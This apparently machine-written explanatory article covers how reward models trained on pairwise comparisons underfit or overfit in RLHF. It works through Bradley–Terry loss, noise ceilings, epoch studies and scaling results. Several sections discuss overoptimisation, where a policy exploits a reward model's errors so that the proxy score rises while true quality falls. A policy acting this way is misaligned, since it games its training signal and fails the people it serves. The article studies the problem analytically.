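# Underfitting and overfitting of reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, and their effect on policy optimisation

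## What does a reward model learn from pairwise comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another AI system, towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. For example, nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, but a person who reads two answers can usually tell which is better. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons. The reward model assigns a single number to any response. Developers then train the language model, called the *policy* in this role, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

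A reward model scores responses in place of annotators, who could never score the huge number that a policy generates during training. Like any statistical model fitted to limited and noisy data, it can underfit, missing distinctions that the comparisons support, or overfit, learning their noise and chance patterns. Reward models are unusual in that an optimiser then searches for responses with high scores, and so tends to find whatever errors the scores contain.

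The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built with the help of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It is now part of a larger process that follows a language model's initial training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this process into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models trained on comparisons belong to preference tuning, where no program can check the answers.

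### One comparison, from label to gradient

Suppose a user asks why there are two tides a day. The language model produces two explanations, A and B, and an annotator prefers A. The training record consists of the prompt, the two responses and the label. (Ouyang and colleagues collected such records in bulk by asking each annotator to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36.)

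The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small linear layer added at the end that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. It processes the prompt with A and the prompt with B separately. Say that the scores come out as 1.2 and 0.4. To compare these numbers with a label, developers need a rule that converts scores into a probability, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model:

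$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that an annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 0.5.

The logistic form is an assumption about how people err. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out a derivation in which an annotator has a hidden utility for each response. A random disturbance, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, shifts each utility independently, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. The difference between two such disturbances follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. The derivation requires the disturbance to have the same spread for every response, which is not true of an annotator who is reliable on recipes but close to guessing on tax law.

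Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The quantity that it minimises is the log loss, the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the tides, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the annotator chosen B, the same scores would have cost 1.17.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), where 1 − σ(gap) is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator choosing the other response. A training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. If the reward model gave A a 0.69 probability of being preferred, the size of this gradient is 0.31 when the annotator chooses A and 0.69 when the annotator chooses B. It is below 0.05 when the preferred response already leads by 3 points and above 0.95 when it trails by 3. *From Approximation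 to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same factor for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Training effort therefore concentrates on the comparisons that the reward model currently gets wrong, and mislabelled comparisons are among them. Also, the force never quite reaches zero. For a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit. What stops the widening is disagreement: if 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), almost exactly 1. With only one label per pair, the restraint has to come from other comparisons that share the same parameters, or from stopping early. (Most developers make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.)

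### Only differences within a prompt count

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to the tides question leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Zhao proves more generally that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, with a different constant for each prompt, does not change the likelihood of the comparisons. The data therefore provide no basis for choosing between reward models that differ only in these constants.

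Scores of 3.1 for a haiku and 0.2 for an answer about tax are therefore no reason to think the haiku is better. A negative score also does not mean that a response is bad, because developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted theirs so that the untrained policy's responses averaged zero.

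The scale of the scores does affect the model's predictions. Doubling every score turns the gap of 0.8 into 1.6 and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. Noisy labels can provide evidence of which probability is more accurate, but noiseless labels can't. If the higher-scoring response wins every time, doubling the scores always lowers the loss, and the size of a gap no longer indicates how strongly people prefer one response. Gao and colleagues trained on noiseless labels and had to rescale their reward models afterwards.

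### From scores to a policy

The simplest instruction to the optimiser would be to maximise the expected score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, taken over responses sampled from the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to preserve the starting policy's fluency and knowledge, and to keep the new policy's responses similar to those that annotators compared.

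For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the sum come out right. The optimal policy is the starting policy tilted exponentially towards high scores. Between any two responses, the odds change by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. If the starting policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring one ends up with a share of 52% at β = 10, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels against $Z(x)$, so the arbitrary zero point does no harm here.

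Nobody can enumerate every possible response, so training only approximates this solution. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in small steps. They applied the penalty at every token.

There is a cruder way to optimise that involves no training of the policy at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, the starting policy produces n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Researchers like it because a single number sets the pressure and because the resulting KL divergence has a formula:

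$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank of a single sample is uniformly distributed on that scale. The best of n samples has density $n u^{n-1}$ at rank u, and averaging the log of that density gives the formula. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 0.64 at n = 4 to 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is still only about 10.

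*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although much earlier literature had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Even if selection returns the better output every time, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n samples, which is normally the case for long answers and moderate n. KL divergence also does not measure optimisation pressure on a common scale across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

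### The noise ceiling

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model scores the annotator's preferred response higher. A reward model cannot reach 100% because the labels are partly random.

Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and that the true scores of the two responses in every pair differ by 1. The better response then wins σ(1) = 73% of the time. A reward model that gave every response its true score would pick the better response in every pair but still disagree with 27% of the labels. Its log loss would be 0.582, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every comparison a probability of one half. No architecture or amount of training can achieve less than 27% disagreement or a log loss below 0.582 on this data.

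| True score gap | Better response wins (highest accuracy) | Lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.663 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.365 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.191 |

Real datasets mix easy pairs with hard ones. If half of the pairs have a gap of 3 and half a gap of 0.2, the accuracy ceiling is 75%, close to the 73% of the uniform case, but the lowest possible log loss is 0.44. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while log loss also depends on the size of the gap. In the uniform case, a reward model that orders every pair correctly but stretches the gaps from 1 to 10 still has an accuracy of 73%, but its log loss rises to 2.69, almost four times that of guessing.

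With human labels, the true scores are unknown, and so is the highest accuracy a reward model could achieve. Researchers usually use the rate at which annotators agree with each other as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of 72.6% (± 1.5) among the labellers who produced their training data and 77.3% (± 1.3) among a separate group who did not. In a cross-validation experiment, their reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy. This is close to the training labellers' agreement rate, but it does not prove that the models had learned everything there was to learn.

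A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Let p be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular response in a pair. A perfect model matches one annotator's label with probability p. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lower when p is between 0.5 and 1, because both of their labels are noisy. If every pair were equally hard, the reported agreement of 72.6% would imply p = 0.836, so the ceiling on accuracy would be 83.6%. If annotators were instead unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement and the ceiling would both be 72.6%. The reported figure fits any ceiling between these two extremes, so the accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models may have been at its ceiling or as much as eleven points below it.

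The figure also depends on which pairs the annotators compare. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that 88.7% of individual listeners sided with the majority on recordings full of audible artefacts, but 76.4% did on clean output from commercial speech systems. When the researchers randomly split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. Presumably agreement also falls in RLHF as a policy improves and its responses become more alike, in which case a ceiling measured on earlier pairs would be too high for later ones.

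The accuracy ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five raters compared AI-generated graphic designs, the average rater matched the panel 74.1% of the time. A model can legitimately beat that by siding with the majority on pairs where individual raters waver. Some disagreement also reflects real differences between annotators, who, as Zhao points out, vary in expertise and values. Where they do, a single score per response averages over a real division of opinion, so even a model at the ceiling loses information about that division.

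### Three different failures

Underfitting, overfitting and overoptimisation can all lead to a disappointing policy, and small invented examples help to tell them apart. In each example, the true score gap within a pair is 1 unless stated otherwise.

A reward model *underfits* when it fails to capture regularities that the comparisons support. Suppose that annotators prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for essays, and that the data contain equal numbers of each. A reward model that can only give length one fixed weight cannot represent both preferences. Any weight that improves its predictions for one kind of prompt worsens them for the other, so the best weight is zero, which gives 50% accuracy and a log loss of 0.693. The best achievable figures are 73% and 0.582. The model falls short of them on both the training comparisons and fresh ones, and collecting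 more comparisons of the same sort would not help.

*Overfitting* means fitting chance features of the training comparisons, which worsens predictions on new comparisons from the same source. Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 pairs with one label each and is flexible enough to memorise every label. Its training accuracy is 100%, but about 269 of the labels it has memorised favour the worse response. If new annotators label the same pairs, the memorised labels match the new ones only 61% of the time, whereas a model that had recovered the true scores would match 73%. If the model memorised each label as a score gap of 5, its log loss on the new labels is 1.97.

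*Overoptimisation* is the regime in which further optimising the policy raises the *proxy reward*, the score that the policy is trained on, but lowers the *gold reward*, the score that stands for what people really want. For example, a policy might produce good responses (true score 1) half of the time and poor responses (true score 0) half of the time. The reward model scores all of them correctly except for one meaningless response with a true score of 0, which the policy produces once in a thousand times and the reward model scores at 8. About one in 500 random pairs contains this response, so the error can lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect.

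The starting policy has an average true score of 0.50. Applying the exponential tilt at β = 2 raises the average to 0.60, because good responses displace poor ones. At β = 1 the average falls to 0.28, because the meaningless response now makes up 62% of the output. Across these three policies, the proxy reward rises from 0.51 to 0.92 to 5.21. The reward model is the same throughout and predicts fresh comparisons equally well.

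Lambert makes the same distinction in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his textbook. In overfitting, two measurements of the same task on different data diverge, whereas in overoptimisation the proxy can improve even on validation data while performance on the real goal gets worse. He also lists three sources of error that match the cases above, taken from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers: the reward model cannot represent the preferences, it overfits its training set, or the policy overoptimises against it.

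Lambert also says that overoptimisation is not a generalisation problem, which is more debatable. Zhao describes it as a generalisation problem caused by distribution shift, where a reward model fitted to one population of responses has to score another. The disagreement is mostly about which new data the reward model is expected to generalise to. The reward model in the last case generalises well to new comparisons from the old policy and badly to responses from the new one. An overfitted reward model generalises badly to new comparisons from the old policy, and may well have more errors for an optimiser to find, but a policy can also exploit a reward model that has not overfitted.

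### Simulations in which the true score is known

The invented cases assume that the true score of every response is known. In a real project it isn't, and asking people to judge the policy's output at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with a simulation that much later work has copied. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so that this *gold model* stood in for human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and set aside 10% for testing. On the rest, they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The difference between the two scores directly measures the damage done by optimising against the proxy, and obtaining it costs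 almost nothing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and comes from a different model family than the proxies, which have between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons.

The two designs differ in label noise, which can affect overfitting. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, the label always favours the response with the higher gold score. The accuracy ceiling is therefore 100%, and a proxy has no wrong labels to memorise, though it can still fit coincidences in a small sample. Aouad and colleagues ran that version and a noisy one, in which they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Some of those labels favour the response with the lower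 gold score, so the ceiling drops below 100% and a flexible proxy can memorise wrong labels.

Even the noisy simulation is in one respect easier than learning from real human preferences. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model because the researchers generated them from it, and the gold reward is by construction something that a neural network with a single output can compute. Human preferences may not meet either condition. Simulations of this kind are good evidence about how proxy and gold scores diverge under optimisation pressure, but weaker evidence about how soon they diverge when the labels come from people.

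## Why does a reward model overfit its comparisons?

The log loss keeps falling as a reward model widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The model overfits when it widens these gaps using details that appear in only a few training comparisons, because no other comparison counteracts the effect. This happens even without a neural network, in an example small enough to solve by hand.

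### Three options and one unlucky label

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) considers three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The reward model is a table with one adjustable score per response, rather than a language model. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times but responses 1 and 3 only once, and their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Option 1 beats option 2 in about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons. The log loss on these is lowest when option 1's score is higher by log(731/269), or 1.0, which is the correct gap. Option 3 appears in only one comparison, against option 1, and has a 0.27 probability of winning it. Suppose it wins. The loss on this comparison is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when option 3 leads by 1 and 0.007 when it leads by 5. Raising option 3's score doesn't affect the loss on any other comparison. The loss therefore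 has no minimum at any finite score, and endless training would raise option 3's score without limit above that of option 1, the only good response of the three.

If option 1 wins the only comparison, the gap goes to infinity in the right direction. The fitted model then ranks the options correctly but assigns zero probability to a result that happens 27% of the time. A second comparison of the same pair with the opposite result would keep the gap finite.

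This is consistent with the standard theorem that fitted Bradley–Terry scores converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, because the theorem assumes that each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the total grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, for any number of comparisons above 500 there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted scores have a higher expected log loss on fresh comparisons than the true scores do, and the gap is larger than any constant.

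The proof uses a version of the example. In a dataset of n comparisons, each comparison is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and between options 1 and 2 otherwise, so even a large dataset contains only one comparison with option 3 on average. The chance of exactly one is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is above 0.36. Option 3 then wins that comparison with probability above 0.26, so the chance that it appears exactly once and wins is above 0.09.

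That figure understates the probability of an infinite expected log loss. An infinite gap in option 1's favour also makes the expected loss infinite, so a single appearance of the pair is enough to cause it whichever option wins, and the probability is at least 0.36. The cases where option 3 wins also affect the policy, because one that always chose the highest-scoring response would settle on option 3 and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

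The unbounded loss also depends on training the table to its limit. If n is 1,000 and training stops when option 3 leads option 1 by 10, a fresh comparison of the two has an average loss of about 7.3. Only one fresh comparison in a thousand is between these options, so the overall average loss rises by just 0.007. Overfitting noticeably raises the overall average only when there are many such pairs.

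A typical record in a preference dataset compares two options once. Fitting a model with a separate score for each option would push the score gap in every such pair to infinity. If the true gaps were 1, about 27% of the fitted gaps would favour the worse option. Zhu and colleagues present their example as a simplified version of this situation, in which there are about as many comparisons as quantities to learn, and the comparisons cover those quantities unevenly.

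Models for ordinary ranking problems have the same weakness. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a method that learns the curve relating score gaps to probabilities instead of assuming it is logistic. The standard Bradley–Terry model did badly when there were few comparisons, probably because of overfitting, and the new method improved on it. But the new method also overfitted if it ran for too many updates, so the researchers chose the number of updates by cross-validation.

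### Why stopping early helps

When all scores start out equal, every comparison pulls with the same strength, because the model gives each label a probability of one half. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step over the whole dataset, the gap between any two options a and b is

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \alpha\,\big[(\text{wins}_a - \text{losses}_a) - (\text{wins}_b - \text{losses}_b)\big]$$

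where α is the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it. Suppose again that option 3 won its only comparison. The net wins are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. Option 1 is comfortably ahead after this step, although it lost to option 3 the only time they met. An option with few comparisons cannot collect many net wins, so it cannot get a very high score.

The protection lasts for a while after the first step. If training follows the gradient of the summed loss in small steps, the gap between options 1 and 2 soon comes within 1% of its final value. Option 3 needs about 50 times as much training to overtake option 1, and about 9,000 times as much to lead it by 5. For a long time in between, the model has learned what the thousand comparisons support but has hardly begun to fit the single comparison.

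Scores after one step have their own flaw, because they follow net wins, which depend on how often annotators saw an option. A response that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, while one that won 90 of 100 has 80, so the weaker response gets the higher score. In the three-option example, option 3 scores far above option 2 even though their true scores are equal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that scores after one step may still be far from the true ones.

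Their theorem is also only a rough model of one *epoch*, or complete pass over the training data, because an epoch contains many steps. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 500 updates per epoch. In real data, most pairs have one label, so there are no frequently compared pairs to learn first.

A reward model learns frequent features sooner than rare ones. Thousands of comparisons may contain a response that ignores the user's instruction, and their gradients add up within the first epoch. An odd phrase that occurs in only one response contributes to a single update in that epoch. By the second epoch, the model has less left to learn about ignored instructions, but the odd phrase contributes another update of nearly the same size as its first.

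During the first epoch, the model scores each comparison before training on it, so its training loss is a fair measure of performance on new comparisons, provided that the comparisons are independent of one another. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every comparison, so the training loss can drop sharply without any improvement on new ones.

### Memorising the wrong labels

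Suppose a reward model has learned the true scores for 1,000 pairs, each with a true gap of 1. About 731 labels favour the better response, and each widens the gap with a pull of 0.269. The remaining 269 favour the worse response, and each narrows the gap with a pull of 0.731. Each group's pull totals about 197, so the two cancel.

These pulls cancel on weights that affect all the pairs equally, so those weights stop changing, but they do not cancel on weights that affect only one pair. A network with billions of parameters has many ways to respond to one particular text, so training can still lower the loss by treating individual pairs as exceptions. The 269 labels that favour the worse response allow the largest reductions, because each has a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.31 for each of the others.

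An annotator might click on the wrong one of two explanations of the tides, and that response might happen to mention Newfoundland. The reward model can fit this label by adding a small bonus for mentioning Newfoundland, but the bonus introduces an error in the score of every future response that does so. A single label doesn't show whether it reflects a mistake or a preference that most people share, so training treats both alike.

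### Why log loss can worsen while accuracy holds

Log loss depends on the size of the score gap, or *margin*, so it can get worse even when the order of every new pair stays the same.

If a reward model orders a share *a* of fresh comparisons as the labels do, and always with the same margin *m*, its log loss is

$$L(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + (1-a)\,m$$

The loss is lowest at the margin m where σ(m) = a, meaning the model's predicted probability equals its accuracy. At 75% accuracy the best margin is about 1.1 and the loss is 0.56. At a margin of 5 the model assigns more than 99% probability to the response it scores higher but is still wrong a quarter of the time, so the loss rises to 1.26, well above the 0.69 from giving both responses equal probability.

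Once a reward model has memorised some of the wrong labels in its training data, it is more accurate on that data than on fresh data. The margin that minimises the training loss matches this higher accuracy, so it is too large for fresh pairs. If the model applies the same margin to fresh pairs and still gets 75% of them right, it is overconfident, because the margin implies a probability above 75% that each of its choices is correct.

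| Training accuracy | Margin that minimises training loss | Log loss on fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.16 |

At 95% training accuracy, the model's probabilities on new comparisons are already worse than assigning 50% to each response, although its ranking is as good as before. Real reward models probably deteriorate less, because their margins tend to be narrower on unfamiliar pairs than on memorised ones. But margins on both widen together to some extent, because a single final layer sets the scale of every score.

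Held-out log loss is therefore likely to start rising before held-out accuracy falls, and researchers who track different measures can disagree about when overfitting began. A rise in log loss also does not necessarily make a model perform worse. Ouyang and colleagues found this with policies, rather than reward models, that they trained on written demonstrations before any reinforcement learning. The policies' validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further training improved both their reward-model scores and their human ratings, and the team trained them for 16 epochs.

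"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that reward model training was very sensitive to the number of epochs. Validation loss clearly deteriorated after more than one epoch, so the reward model was trained for only one. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect.

### Comparisons from the same ranking

The comparisons that come from a single InstructGPT ranking are not independent. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 comparisons, which could carry up to 36 bits of information if their labels were independent. But nine responses can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. A single mistake can also affect several comparisons. An annotator who misreads a good response and puts it last creates up to eight wrong labels, all involving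 that response.

Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a shuffled dataset, a response from a ranking of K takes part in up to K − 1 separate updates, so for K = 9, one nominal epoch can train the model on the same text eight times. If a labeller misread a response and ranked it last, eight separate updates would lower its score, seven of them after the model had already trained on it.

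Their solution was to keep all the comparisons from a ranking in the same batch. The loss for one prompt is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where the sum runs over all $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs in the ranking. The model scores each response once, and all of its comparisons contribute to one update. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight. Without the division, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

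Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping stopped the overfitting and greatly improved both validation accuracy and log loss. It also saved computation, since nine responses need nine passes through the network instead of one for each of their 36 comparisons. The wrong labels remain in the data, so training still moves the misread response's score in the wrong direction, but only once per epoch.

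The episode shows that the number of epochs can be misleading. Memorisation depends on how often the model trains on the same text, and a dataset can repeat text within a single epoch, which its size doesn't reveal. The same problem could arise if a developer paired one popular response with many alternatives, or merged public datasets that share prompts and answers.

### Overfitting to the annotators

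A reward model might also learn the tastes of the particular people who labelled its data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their labellers into five groups, training reward models on the labels from four and testing them on the fifth. They rotated through the groups and used three random seeds. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the held-out group with 69.6% (± 0.9) accuracy, compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for labellers in the training groups.

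The difference of 2.8 points is small but larger than the stated uncertainty. It is about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing, so most of what the model learned carried over to other people. The test doesn't measure overfitting in the strict sense, because the fifth group's labels come from different people. A model could fit the shared preferences of four groups perfectly, without memorising any noise in their labels, and still do worse on a fifth group with slightly different preferences.

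All five groups also came from one pool of contractors, whom OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its own researchers. The drop could well be larger for annotators from outside that pool.

### How many epochs are too many?

Several developers and researchers agree with the InstructGPT team that one epoch is best. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, after relabelling the pairs with Bradley–Terry probabilities from a 6-billion-parameter model. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. (Their proposed remedy, iterative data smoothing, softens the labels as training goes on.)

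*Command A* (2025), a technical report on Cohere's language model, reports that its reward models memorised so heavily that a second epoch over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". The developers switched to training in two stages, beginning with a single epoch over about 4 million lower-quality examples that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, found that training a 72-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch gave better results than the longer schedules the team tried.

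*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports contrary evidence. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets for five epochs to study how their predictions changed, and accuracy on held-out comparisons had not fallen significantly by the end. For reinforcement learning, however, they used models whose training they had stopped when held-out accuracy ceased to improve, usually after one or two epochs.

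The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2*, a paper about a benchmark for reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, with different learning rates, starting models and datasets. In eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and dataset they listed, the highest-scoring model had trained for two epochs. They concluded that training for more than one epoch can help.

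This result is good evidence that a second epoch need not be harmful, but not that developers should generally prefer two epochs. If the number of epochs made no difference and the team had tried all three settings equally often, about six of the 18 winners would have trained for two epochs, which is not far from the actual eight. Picking the best of many runs also shows what a setting can achieve with favourable learning rates and seeds, not how it performs on average. Malik and colleagues also found that training a reward model for several epochs did not inherently harm the policy. Gao and colleagues had examined this question earlier by comparing four epochs with one.

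| Work | Training data | Learning rate | Effect of further epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Validation loss worsened |
| Zhu and colleagues | Public pairs, relabelled by a model | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Test loss rose after 1–2 epochs |
| Singhal and colleagues | 18,000 to 100,000 pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | No significant fall in accuracy after 5 |
| *Command A* | About 4 million examples in the first stage | Up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Collapse in the second epoch |
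| Malik and colleagues | 80,000 to 350,000 pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 of 18 best models used two |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Human preference pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | One epoch gave the best results |

These projects differ in several ways at once, so any explanation of their disagreement is partly a guess. The choice of measure probably explains much of it. Ouyang et al. and Zhu et al. saw log loss worsen, while the favourable reports from Singhal et al. and Malik et al. concern accuracy. A reward model could produce both results if its margins widened while its ranking stayed the same. But the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Zhu et al. also tracked accuracy, and it dropped significantly on the helpful-and-harmless data but not on a dataset of summary comparisons.

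Overfitting also depends on whether the model memorises its training pairs at all. Singhal and colleagues recorded the score gap for every training pair from the second epoch to the fifth. Most gaps stayed close to zero, which means that the models failed to fit most of their training data. A model that has not memorised its wrong labels is unlikely to get worse on fresh comparisons. The researchers also merged low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, into their reward models before reinforcement learning. This suggests that they froze most of the original weights during training, which would have limited the models' capacity to memorise. The absence of overfitting in these models looks more like a sign of underfitting than of healthy training.

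Label noise probably matters too. The larger of the two datasets used by Malik and colleagues contains 270,000 preferences from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the smaller is a curated selection from existing datasets. A single AI judge may be biased, but it is likely to be more consistent than a group of contractors who agree 73% of the time. That would leave fewer noisy labels to memorise in a second epoch. The relabelled data of Zhu and colleagues fit this account, because labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities are noisy even when a model supplies them.

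The learning rate only partly explains which reward models overfit. The highest rate in the table coincides with the worst collapse, as expected, since larger steps fit individual examples faster. But Zhu et al. and Singhal et al. used the same rate and got opposite results, and *Nemotron-Cascade* favours a single epoch even though its rate is among the lowest. The studies also differed in batch size and model size, both of which affect how far a given learning rate moves the model.

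Convention also partly determines how many epochs a reward model is trained for. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with rewards that a program can check, limits its Bradley–Terry models to one epoch because earlier work had found that they overfit beyond that. It applies the same limit to its other models that output a single score, to keep the comparison fair. Its generative reward models, which judge a response by producing the word "yes" or "no", trained for three epochs. Malik and colleagues point out that recent reward models trained for several epochs came without any explicit account of experiments behind that choice. The one-epoch rule is a reasonable default for noisy human labels, but far fewer experiments support it than its popularity suggests.

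Whether to train on the same comparisons twice may matter less with larger datasets, because repetition has much less benefit when so many different comparisons are available. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained its reward models on 26 million curated pairs, about 74 times as many as in the largest mixture that Malik and colleagues used. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, scored highest among the leading models that Malik and colleagues listed.

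## Why does a reward model underfit its comparisons?

A reward model can underfit if training stops after one epoch, which protects it from memorising its labels but may not give it time to learn the patterns they share. It can also underfit if it is too small, if it has too few comparisons to learn from, or if no single score per response can express the preferences. In each case, the log loss on new comparisons is higher than it needs to be.

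| Cause | Loss on the training comparisons | What lowers the loss on fresh ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model too small | Stays high however long training lasts | A larger model |
| Too few comparisons | High after one pass, low if training continues | More comparisons |
| Training too short or too strongly regularised | High, but would fall with more training or a weaker penalty | The same change, up to a point |
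| Preferences that one score cannot express | Stays high wherever the same responses recur | A model with a richer output, or with more information about the annotator |

Having too few comparisons is an odd cause of underfitting, because a few hundred comparisons may not support many distinctions that a model could miss. A flexible model overfits them if it trains for long enough. After one short pass, however, it looks like a model that is too small, because its predictions are close to guessing on both the comparisons it trained on and new ones. Gao and colleagues saw this below about 2,000 comparisons.

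### Model size and the number of comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the first two causes on human comparisons of summaries. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of validation accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. Over the full ranges, data added roughly 3 points and size 11, so the weakest models were underfitting mainly because they were small.

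These rates did not carry over to other data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits the accuracy of reward models on comparisons about helpfulness with

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 point and doubling the model only 0.5. The researchers could not find a similar formula for the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, where performance changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

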